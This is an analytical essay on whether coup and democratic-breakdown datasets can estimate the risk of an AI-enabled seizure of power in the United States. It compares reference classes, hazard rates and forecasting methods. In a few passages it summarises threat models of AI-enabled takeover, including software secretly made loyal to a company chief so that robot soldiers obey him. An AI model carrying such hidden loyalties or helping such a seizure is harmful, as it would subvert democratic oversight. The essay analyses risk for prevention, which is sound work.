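# Whether the history of coups and democratic breakdown can inform the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power

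## The dispute and the terms it uses

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group illegitimately takes control of a state with the help of advanced artificial intelligence. This has never happened, so any estimate of its likelihood has to rely on other evidence. Political scientists keep long records of coups and democratic collapses, and forecasters often start with the frequency of past seizures and adjust it for whatever is new. People disagree about whether this is a sensible starting point.

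A forecaster estimating the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power in the United States over the next thirty years could start from the world's coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. Another forecaster could start from countries that resemble the United States. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) did roughly that with a statistical model, and on one measure put the chance that American democracy would break down in a given year at about 4 in 10,000. A third could set frequencies aside and think through the steps a plotter would need to take. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, did this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He gave 10% for the United States, called the number "very made up", and defended it by imagining a couple of steps with a 40% chance each.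 These figures don't describe the same event, because Treisman's covers any end to democracy, with or without AI, and Davidson gave no period for his. They still show how much an estimate depends on its starting point.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how someone could use AI to seize power. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that could do the work for which plotters have always needed other people. They think the people most likely to attempt a seizure are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI. A president might order robot soldiers to shut down the legislature, or a chief executive might have secretly made the software that runs the robots loyal to himself.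 A seizure of power is an AI-enabled coup if it is abrupt, but it can also be gradual, as when a leader uses AI to remove one check on his power after another. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also covers cases in which no one seizes a state, because a few people could come to make all the important decisions through wealth alone.

### Coups, self-coups and slower takeovers

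A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other elites to take over the government by force or the threat of it. To count coups, Powell and Thyne use a narrower definition that requires an overt attempt by people inside the state apparatus to remove the sitting chief executive. They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which deposed him for three days, counts as a failure. The plotters can be civilians, as in 1962, when Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because the army would not back him. Powell and Thyne exclude legal pressure from the military, such as General Anupong's advice to Thailand's prime minister to step down in 2008.

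They also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does include conspiracies. Its latest version lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

A self-coup is an abrupt, illegal move by a sitting leader to take powers that belong to the legislature, the courts or the voters. The usual example is Peru, where President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support on 5 April 1992. TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* uses the Spanish term for such events. Scholars disagree about which events qualify. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) used eight international datasets to identify 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He noted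 that his sources disagreed even about where and when self-coups had happened.

Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups from their candidate events because the leader was the one seizing power and nobody was trying to unseat him. That is reasonable for a study of coups, but a forecaster who starts from their list of 227 successful coups will miss much of what the forecast is meant to cover. Of the three groups that worry Forethought, only military officials would reliably be counted under Powell and Thyne's rules. A president who took over would be staging a self-coup, and the head of an AI company is not part of the state apparatus.

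Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader removes the checks on the office step by step, often by legal means, such as changing the rules for appointing judges and then filling the legislature with loyalists. Hungary since 2010 is the most cited example. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) argues that this form has become more common since the Cold War, while traditional coups and self-coups have declined.

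Davidson uses "executive coup" for all takeovers by sitting leaders, and in the interview he agrees that a self-coup is the same thing. For estimating probabilities, it is better to separate self-coups from gradual takeovers. A self-coup has a date and openly breaks the law. Gradual takeovers are harder to count because observers can agree on the outcome but be unable to say which measure was decisive. Venezuela is an example, which Davidson describes as a fairly healthy democracy for decades and an authoritarian country by 2020. *Incumbent takeovers*, an article that groups together all power expansions by sitting leaders, lists 495 of them by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, including takeovers by leaders who were already dictators.

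### Backsliding, breakdown and the datasets

Backsliding is a decline in democratic quality, whether or not democracy ends. Spain is a useful example because nothing dramatic followed: Treisman lists it among the five liberal democracies whose quality fell furthest between 2000 and 2017, along with Poland, Hungary, Greece and the United States, and it remained a democracy throughout. (Bermeo's own definition is a little different. She means the weakening or elimination of democratic institutions by people in the state, and so includes coups.)

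Democratic breakdown is a country's fall below the threshold for democracy in a given dataset. On one index, Venezuela fell below it in 2008, after 51 years as a democracy. Breakdown can happen by any of the routes above, sometimes by two at once. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament, scrapped the constitution and suspended supreme court justices, and the military then ousted him. Treisman attributes that breakdown to the president, who acted first.

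A country can backslide a long way without breaking down, but much talk about democracies "dying" confuses the two. Treisman distinguishes them. In *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarizes a talk in which he rated the odds of an American breakdown as extremely low but considered an erosion of democratic quality still quite plausible.

A consolidated democracy is one that observers judge unlikely to break down, usually because it is rich, old or both. The United States is the standard example. In 2018, by the figures Treisman uses, it had an income of about $55,000 a head and had been a democracy for 219 years on the most generous count. The claim that consolidated democracies are safe is true by definition if "consolidated" means "will not break down". It is informative only if consolidation is judged by something that can be checked in advance,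 such as income or age.

Four datasets supply most of the evidence about all this:

- Polity scores each country every year from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to +10 (which it labels "consolidated democracy"), mainly on political competition and constraints on the executive, and a score of 6 or more makes a democracy.
- Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, rates many separate elements of democracy, in some cases back to 1789, and sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies.
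- Freedom House, an American non-profit, has rated political rights and civil liberties since 1972 and classes countries as free, partly free or not free. Researchers often treat "free" as a stand-in for "democratic", although the ratings don't measure democracy as such.
- The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records when a country first met particular electoral conditions, for instance competitive elections in which virtually all adults could vote.

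The four measures mostly agree. Treisman reports a correlation of 0.89 between Polity's scores and Freedom House's ratings of political rights, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But they disagree on some important cases. Freedom House and V-Dem both record a breakdown of democracy in Hungary in 2018. Treisman's list of the richest democracies to fail implies that Polity and the Lexical Index did not. The measures also disagree about the age of American democracy. V-Dem dates it from 1921, after women won the vote, which makes it less than half as old as Polity does.

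### From past cases to a probability

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event occurred. The base rate of success is just under half for Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded, but a third for the 12 attempts in Europe.

For breakdowns, researchers usually count in country-years, meaning one country observed for one year, so that ten democracies watched for a decade supply a hundred. From these they estimate a hazard: the probability that a democracy still standing breaks down in a given year. Treisman's figure of 4 in 10,000 is a hazard, estimated for a country with the income, growth and political history of the United States in 2018, and it uses Polity's line between democracy and non-democracy. Turning a hazard into a longer forecast takes one formula. If the yearly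 hazard is *h* and stays the same for *n* years, the chance of at least one breakdown is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* = 0.0004 and *n* = 30, the formula gives about 1.2%. Treisman's hazard for the United States losing its "free" rating from Freedom House is 0.006, which gives about 16.5%. The two results don't contradict each other, because losing that rating can be a milder event than ceasing to be a democracy, but a careless forecaster could easily quote either as "the historical risk". Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The formula also assumes that *h* stays the same for thirty years, which AI puts in doubt.

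A prior is the probability assigned before considering the particulars of a case. The Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* gives an example. It uses 1,076 country-years of democracy to arrive at a range of 0.2% to 1%, but calls this "just a prior" that still had to be combined with what was known about the United States in 2020.

The simplest way to add the particulars to the prior is to multiply the prior odds by a factor that expresses how strongly the particulars favour the event. A prior of 1.2% is odds of about 1 to 83, and Davidson's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so getting from one to the other takes a factor of a little over nine. Somebody who accepts Treisman's hazard as a prior and Davidson's number as a conclusion must therefore believe that advanced AI multiplies the odds about ninefold. This comparison is rough, since it reads Davidson's number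 as a thirty-year probability and treats the two events as if they were the same.

Two further terms concern what can go wrong with the prior itself. Comparability means that the same causes determine the outcome in the past cases and the new one. The 1962 coup attempt in Senegal failed because it lacked military support, so it is little help in forecasting whether a plotter who needs none would succeed. Non-stationarity is change over time in the process that produces the events, which makes past frequencies a misleading guide to future ones. The rate of successful coups changed in this way well before AI was an issue. Powell and Thyne found 12 in 1963 alone and 12 more in 1966, but only 12 in the whole period from 2003 to 2010.

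### The two objections

One objection to starting from history is that the record understates the risk. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions, but no past plotter had machines that could replace soldiers and officials. If a plotter can do without soldiers, their loyalty is no longer a reason to expect coups to be rare, and the estimate of the risk should go up.

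The opposite objection is that a worldwide base rate overstates the risk, because coups and breakdowns cluster in poor or young democracies. On this view, rich, old democracies have survived so reliably that an AI coup in a country like the United States is implausible. Treisman provides the best evidence for this, although his paper is about democratic decline in general and does not discuss AI.

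Neither side thinks a forecaster can estimate the risk just by counting past seizures of power, so each adds a claim about why democracies survived. The first argument holds that survival depended on the cooperation of many people, which AI might make unnecessary. The second holds that it depended on wealth and long experience of democracy, which would continue to protect democracies whatever tools a plotter had. The two sides largely agree on the historical facts but disagree about whether past cases are comparable to an AI-enabled seizure. 80,000 Hours accepts that mature democracies almost never have coups but argues that AI could change this, while Treisman accepts that his forecasts hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist.

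The division is imperfect because the historical record differs by type of seizure. Davidson thinks mature democracies have been robust against their armies but noticeably less robust against their own elected leaders, a point he makes before discussing AI. Treisman has since also addressed the danger from elected leaders in the United States, in an interview the European Center for Populism Studies published as *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*. A forecaster could accept the reassuring record on military coups and still doubt that it applies to a seizure of power by a president.

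## What a reference class can and cannot show

### One case, many classes

A forecaster who wants the thirty-year risk for the United States can choose from many reference classes. The United States is a presidential democracy, a rich country, a nuclear power and a place where private companies build the most advanced AI. Each description puts it in a different set of countries, and coups and breakdowns have been more common in some sets than in others. A dataset can supply the rate for each set, but it can't determine which rate applies to the United States. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

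The logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. An actuary with separate figures for Englishmen, fifty-year-olds and people with consumption could reach three different estimates of that chance.

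Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it doesn't always determine which class to use. Narrowing the class makes the cases more like the one in question but leaves fewer of them, until only the United States remains. There may also be no single narrowest class. If reliable statistics exist for presidential democracies and for rich democracies, but there are too few rich presidential democracies to provide them, Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which of the two classes to use. People must also judge which statistics are reliable, and that is most of what they disagree about in the dispute about AI.

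Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for other interpretations of probability as well as for the view that probabilities are frequencies. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, and the answer depends on how one divides them. Propensity theories treat a probability as the tendency of some set-up to produce a result, so someone has to specify the set-up. Logical theories make probability relative to a body of evidence and a language for describing it. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence. Those who require only that a person's degrees of confidence be consistent with one another avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide action. Those who also require confidence to match known frequencies still face the problem,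 because they have to choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, a country has one probability of breakdown given that it is rich and another given that it is presidential, but no unconditional probability of breakdown. He concedes that this solves only half the problem, because a person who has to act still needs to know which conditional probability to use. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly concludes that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's confidence, whatever one thinks a probability is.

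*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million drivers, but not a forecaster considering one country over one thirty-year period.

### The outside view

There are still good reasons to use reference classes. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. They called this the inside view. Someone who takes the outside view ignores the details of the case and looks at how a class of similar cases turned out.

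Daniel Kahneman's own example was a team he joined to write a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, Seymour Fox, then recalled that around 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In the McKinsey Quarterly, he called the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke and didn't want it to count as evidence. He claimed more generally that the outside view indicates the right ballpark "if the reference class is properly chosen".

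Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to detect the second kind of reasoning, the use of comparison classes, in forecasters' written explanations (*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, 2022). Among 485 forecasters in one tournament, those who used comparison classes more tended to be somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. In a larger, four-year tournament the correlation was 0.32, higher than for any other feature they examined in the explanations.

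An earlier study found a similar benefit, but it relied on forecasters ticking a box to report that they had used a comparison class, and Karvetski and colleagues consider it far from decisive. The ticks matched the forecasters' written explanations only loosely. Karvetski and colleagues' own result is still a correlation, and skilled forecasters may do many other things differently. Some experimental support comes from the four-year tournament, which randomly assigned people to training that covered reference classes among other things. The training improved accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations, half as much as working in a team did.

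So the outside view seems to help modestly with questions that resolve within weeks or about a year. These tournaments couldn't test whether it helps with a thirty-year forecast about a new technology. Karvetski and colleagues also accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class of dissimilar cases.

The phrase "outside view" has come to cover much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging the results of several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI progress appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. Kokotajlo did not object to reference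 classes, but he complained that the other methods benefit from their good reputation. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he encountered involved a reference class. Some readers thought he went too far, and one defended the distinction between outside and inside views as a useful one between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms.

His complaint applies to arguments about AI coups. Treisman's estimate of the hazard for the United States is an outside view in the original sense, because he based it on the records of many countries. Someone who dismisses robot soldiers as too strange may also claim to be taking the outside view, but none of the tournament evidence supports that kind of reasoning.

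### Shared causes and a stable process

A reference class is informative when its cases are comparable and the process that produces them is stable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat similarity of process as a matter of degree. They put coin tosses at one end of a spectrum, because past tosses are a highly reliable guide to future ones. Car accidents come next. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are further along, and the choice of class is much less clear. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, for instance, so a forecaster estimating whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

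Plenty of data won't help if they come from a different process from the one being forecast. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the probability of extinction by extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far. The estimate would probably be tiny, but it would describe current technology, and the people who worry about extinction are worried about future technology.

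Bertrand Russell's chicken is the classic warning. A man feeds the chicken every day of its life and then one day wrings its neck. Suppose the chicken uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from an unbroken run. After *n* feedings the chance of being fed tomorrow is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which comes to 99% after a hundred days. The chicken's confidence rises every day and is at its highest on the morning it dies.

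The chicken did the arithmetic correctly, but it took the feeding as a sign of goodwill when the man was fattening it for the table. It could have made a better prediction by looking at what had happened to the other chickens on the farm. Forecasters of AI-enabled coups have no such reference class, because no country has yet been through a period in which a plotter could replace soldiers and officials with machines.

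The story is easy to abuse, though, because anyone can tell it against any reassuring record, even that of the sun rising. It only has force if there is some reason to think the process is about to change, and the person telling it should give that reason. Forethought does offer one for AI. If that reason is right, the long survival of rich democracies could be a poor guide to their future, as the chicken's hundred days were to its own.

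### Nothing, little, or wrong in a known direction

People who say that history is no guide to AI coups can mean at least three different things.

The most sweeping claim is that a forecaster can learn nothing from past seizures of power. To prove this, someone would have to show that nothing that decided the outcome of past attempts would matter in an AI-enabled one. I doubt anyone could, and a thought experiment suggests that few people believe the claim.

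If soldiers had overthrown fifteen rich, old democracies since 1950, most people would think an AI-enabled coup in such a country more likely than they do now, if only because courts, officials and voters there would have proved easier to overcome. Anyone who would raise their estimate in that case should treat the fact that it didn't happen as some evidence that the risk is lower.

A weaker claim, that forecasters can learn a little from history but not much, is easier to support. It is enough to show that there are few relevant cases, that the rates have changed over time, or that only some of the old causes still apply. Accepting this claim needn't change a forecaster's estimate, but it should make the estimate more responsive to new evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, but one treats that figure as if it rested on 1,000 comparable observations and the other as if it rested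 on ten. If a seizure then occurs in the next comparable case, a standard Bayesian calculation moves the first to about 1.1% and the second to 10%.

The third claim is that the historical rate is wrong in a known direction. It is the most useful to a forecaster and needs the most proof. Someone who makes it has to identify what kept the rate low and show that AI would weaken it without other effects of AI canceling this out. For example, a government might use AI to watch its own officers, which would make a military coup harder. Putting a number on the risk also requires a rough estimate of the net effect. The objections that the record understates the risk and that a worldwide rate overstates it are both claims of this kind.

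No past plotter had advanced AI, which makes the record of coups and democratic breakdown weaker evidence about the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power. That difference alone doesn't show that the record understates the risk. Someone who thinks the record is worthless can still believe that the risk is high, but they need grounds that don't depend on the record.

### What ignorance does and doesn't support

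The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He concluded that extinction is one distant possibility among many and that society should go ahead with AI. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) replied that this reasoning commits the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

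Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because they aren't equally likely. Base rates don't support the argument either, because the result depends on what one counts. Counting about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, gives a risk near zero. Counting the times a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, and assuming it wiped out its predecessor each time, gives a risk near 100%. He calls trading such counts "reference class tennis". The second count is doubtful because a species can also evolve into its successor, but noticing that means arguing about causes, which he thinks people should do.

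Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who also argued more specifically that people who reason about the future at length become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together. This would be a bias in a known direction, and it could affect how people judge the risk of AI coups. A writer can describe a plotter's plan in a page, but it is harder to imagine in advance the many small ways officials, judges and rivals might spoil it.

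It is equally a fallacy to argue that the risk of an AI-enabled coup must be high because nobody can rule one out. Even 50%, which Alexander recommends for a statement one knows nothing about, isn't a neutral figure for real events. If a forecaster gives each of ten countries a 50% chance of an AI-enabled coup and treats them as independent, the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If the forecaster instead assigns equal probabilities to an abrupt seizure, a gradual seizure and no seizure in one country, the chance of a seizure there is two-thirds. Hájek found this problem in the classical interpretation of probability. Alexander himself put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and holds that any estimate other than 50% needs a specific argument to support it.

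Forecasters can report their ignorance separately instead of forcing it into a low or high probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Based on the visible faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so what Lohn calls the belief in a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so its plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three hidden faces.

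Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that the difference between plausibility and probability can matter a great deal for AI. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. That estimate could rest on strong evidence or on almost none, with a quarter of the evidence pointing towards catastrophe and the rest against in either case. Lohn puts the plausibility of a catastrophe at 0.25 when the evidence is strong and 0.997 when there is almost none. He expects some of these figures to be alarmingly large, and thinks they may prompt more aggressive policy. A policymaker who read 0.997 as a probability would commit the mirror-image fallacy. Lohn also acknowledges that his methods for combining experts' views can produce paradoxical results, and that the experts are still trying to quantify something nobody knows.

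### Is there any usable class for AI catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by appealing to good judgment. Forecasters can combine the first two for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There is no such theory for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

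That leaves judgment, and here experts disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with excellent track records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a track record can show whom to trust on such questions. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet showing that the first was better under a common scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts.

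That figure depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and most of the questions aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every true probability was below 1%, roughly a thousand independent forecasts would be enough under the same rule. Forecasting breakdown each year in a hundred democracies would produce that many in ten years, but those forecasts wouldn't be fully independent, and skill at predicting ordinary breakdowns might not carry over to AI.

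Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves, for example, maintain that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She also thinks changes in an estimate can be informative even when its level is doubtful. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting in general but weaker evidence for forecasting AI catastrophe, since Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014 and the question resolved within weeks.

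A reader of the original essay objected that, given the uncertainty, estimates of extinction risk could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at length why the estimates might be too high, but they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for deciding policy, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

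Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about extinction, and it applies less strongly to an AI-enabled seizure of power. Human extinction has never happened, whereas there are hundreds of recorded coup attempts. Presidents and generals have often wanted more power than the law allowed, and there is plenty of evidence about how often they tried to take it and how courts, officials and crowds responded. However, a plotter who needs few helpers has no precedent. An AI-enabled seizure therefore falls somewhere between ordinary political events and extinction on Narayanan and Kapoor's spectrum.

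## How the choice of class changes the estimate

Forecasters can at least count the ordinary political part of the risk, and they can do it in several ways. Each way produces a yearly hazard, *h*. If it stays constant, the chance of at least one event in thirty years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^30

The table applies this formula to several classes that include the United States or might be thought to resemble it. The coup rates use Powell and Thyne's counts, and the breakdown rates use Treisman's. The last two rows reflect Tom Davidson's judgement, from an interview transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Their yearly hazards are calculated from his thirty-year figures.

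| Cases | Event counted | Yearly hazard | Thirty-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the Americas, 1950–2010 | Successful coup | 3.8% | 69% |
| All states, 1950–2010 | Successful coup | 2.7% | 55% |
| All states, 2003–2010 | Successful coup | 0.8% | 21% |
| European states, 1950–2010 | Successful coup | 0.19% | 5.5% |
| All democracies, 2000–2018 | Breakdown (V-Dem) | 2.2% | 49% |
| All democracies, 2000–2018 | Breakdown (Polity) | 1.2% | 31% |
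| A country like the United States | Loss of "free" rating (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 16.5% |
| A country like the United States | Breakdown (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| A country like the United States | Breakdown (Polity) | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| A country like the United States | Breakdown (Lexical Index) | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |
| Democracy as a worldwide trend, 200 years old | The trend ends | Falls with age | 13% |
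| United States, judgement ignoring AI | Takeover through existing political trends | 0.07% | 2% |
| United States, judgement including AI | AI-enabled coup | 0.35% | 10% |

The probabilities range from less than one in 100,000 to more than two in three. Much of that spread arises because the rows cover different countries, events and years, not because of AI or disagreement about history.

### Which countries

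Powell and Thyne recorded 227 successful coups in the 61 years from 1950 to 2010. They don't say how many states existed each year, and the number more than doubled over the period, but an average of about 140 is a fair guess. The hazard is then 227 / (61 × 140), or about 2.7% per state per year, which gives a state a 55% chance of at least one successful coup over thirty years. That chance doesn't depend very much on the guess, since it would be 61% with 120 states and 51% with 160.

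A bigger problem is that the average describes hardly any country. If every state had faced the same risk, a state that existed for the whole period would have had a better than 95% chance of at least one coup attempt, successful or not. But attempts took place in only 94 states, about half as many as exist today. Some countries had repeated coups while others had none, so 55% is too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

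Grouping countries by region changes the estimate greatly. The Americas, which include the United States, had 70 successful coups among an average of 30 states, which gives a country a 69% chance of at least one successful coup in thirty years. Europe had four among about 35 states, which gives 5.5%. Few people would use the 69% figure for the United States just because it is in the Americas. The argument for the European figure is that more of Europe's countries resemble the United States in wealth and politics, but anyone who thinks those features matter most might as well group countries by them directly.

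In Treisman's figures, 22 democracies broke down between 2000 and 2018 on Polity's measure. If there were about 95 democracies in an average year, a democracy picked at random had a 1.2% chance of breaking down each year, or 31% over thirty years. For a country like the United States, Treisman's model gives a hazard of 0.04% a year, or 1.2% over thirty years. Both estimates use the same dataset and definition of breakdown. The model also draws on much older records, but most of the drop from 31% to 1.2% comes from the choice of cases.

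Nearly all of the reassurance people take from the record comes from that drop, which nobody could have found just by counting breakdowns. At a hazard of .0004, one would expect a single breakdown in 2,500 country-years. The whole sample has 3,656 country-years, and most of those belong to democracies that were poorer or younger than the United States. So the 1.2% is an extrapolation. It depends on the model being right about how much income and experience protect a democracy, and on that protection continuing to grow at levels of both that few countries have reached.

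### Which event

A successful coup and the end of a democracy are different things. Powell and Thyne's list includes coups against dictators, such as the one that removed Laureano Gómez in Colombia in 1953, which have little bearing on whether a democracy will survive. It also leaves out self-coups, which do affect whether a democracy survives. Including failed attempts would bring the count to 457 events and raise the thirty-year figure for all states from 55% to 81%. The Cline Center's list follows different rules and covers more years. Its 472 realized coups, with an average of 150 states, would give a thirty-year figure of about 70%.

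The choice of event matters even more in Treisman's estimates for the United States. He puts the yearly hazard at .006 for losing Freedom House's "free" rating, and at .0007 for ceasing to be a democracy on V-Dem's measure, .0004 on Polity's and .0000002 on the Lexical Index. The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, although all four are for the same country and come from versions of the same model.

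Some countries that lose the "free" rating remain democracies, but that explains only part of the gap between Freedom House and Polity. Treisman notes that two-thirds of the country-years that Freedom House rates "partly free" are non-democracies on Polity's scale. A crude correction, cutting the Freedom House hazard by a third to .004, still leaves it ten times the Polity figure. Freedom House's record is also shorter, with about half as many country-years, and its events have different causes. Sitting leaders caused 76% of the losses of "free" status but only 49% of the breakdowns on Polity's measure, where coups caused another 44%. A forecaster worried mainly about presidents may therefore have some reason to look at the Freedom House figure, even though it measures a milder event.

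The Lexical Index figure is hard to take seriously as a probability. It implies one breakdown in five million country-years, but the model behind it used only 4,148. In that model, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a country's past years of democracy multiplies the hazard by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.078 in the Polity model. A coefficient that extreme usually indicates a poorly determined model, and it is of very little use for forecasting how safe old democracies are.

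The Polity estimate looks more stable. A simpler model, without the variables that made no clear difference, gives an annual hazard of .0005, or 1.5% over thirty years. In an earlier article for Good Authority, Treisman put the American hazard in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, or less than about 1% over thirty years. The ratios he draws from these models vary more. Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018 according to the main model, but 62 times according to the simpler one.

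The exact figures for all four hazards come from a September 2021 draft, but the general conclusion survived. Treisman published on the subject again in 2023, and Kaufman's *Democratic Resilience in the United States* summarizes that study as finding an extremely low rate of breakdown in countries with high incomes and long democratic histories.

The estimate also depends on where a dataset sets the threshold for democracy. A model based on Polity's data implied a hazard of 4 in 10,000 for the United States in 2018, but Polity coded the country as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman argues that this decision contradicted Polity's own criteria and earlier practice, though he allows that a very rare event might really have happened. If the coding is correct, either the United States was very unlucky or the model was wrong about it. Rejecting the coding requires a reason to trust Polity's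 judgement on the thousands of other country-years in the model.

V-Dem's more recent assessment is less drastic. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its liberal democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to the Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. That was about three times the next-largest fall in any country that year, and it left the United States 51st out of 179. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes, so the event to which Treisman gave a hazard of .0007 has not happened.

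The United States has, however, undergone a milder form of decline, losing its liberal-democratic status on V-Dem's measure. Treisman also modelled this kind of loss, and he described the recent American hazard as extremely low on every indicator. This is one event in one country, and it depends on V-Dem's expert ratings, but it is a reason to trust the model less on milder forms of decline.

A lower starting score should also raise the estimate for the more serious event, democratic breakdown. The model takes account of how far above the threshold a country starts, because a country close to it has less far to fall. Its coefficients imply that a fall of 0.1 in V-Dem's separate score for electoral democracy multiplies the hazard of breakdown by about 3.6. A fall of that size would raise the 2.1% estimate to about 7%, before accounting for any effect of AI. In an interview with the European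 Center for Populism Studies, Treisman said nobody yet knows whether the United States faces an intense challenge that its democracy will defeat or a long-term erosion.

### Which years

The choice of period can change the estimate as much as the choice of countries. The 12 successful coups of 2003–2010, among about 190 states, give a hazard of 0.8% a year, or 21% over thirty years. The thirty-year figure based on the whole period from 1950 is 55%. Both figures use the same event and dataset, and the cases differ only in that there were more states by 2003–2010.

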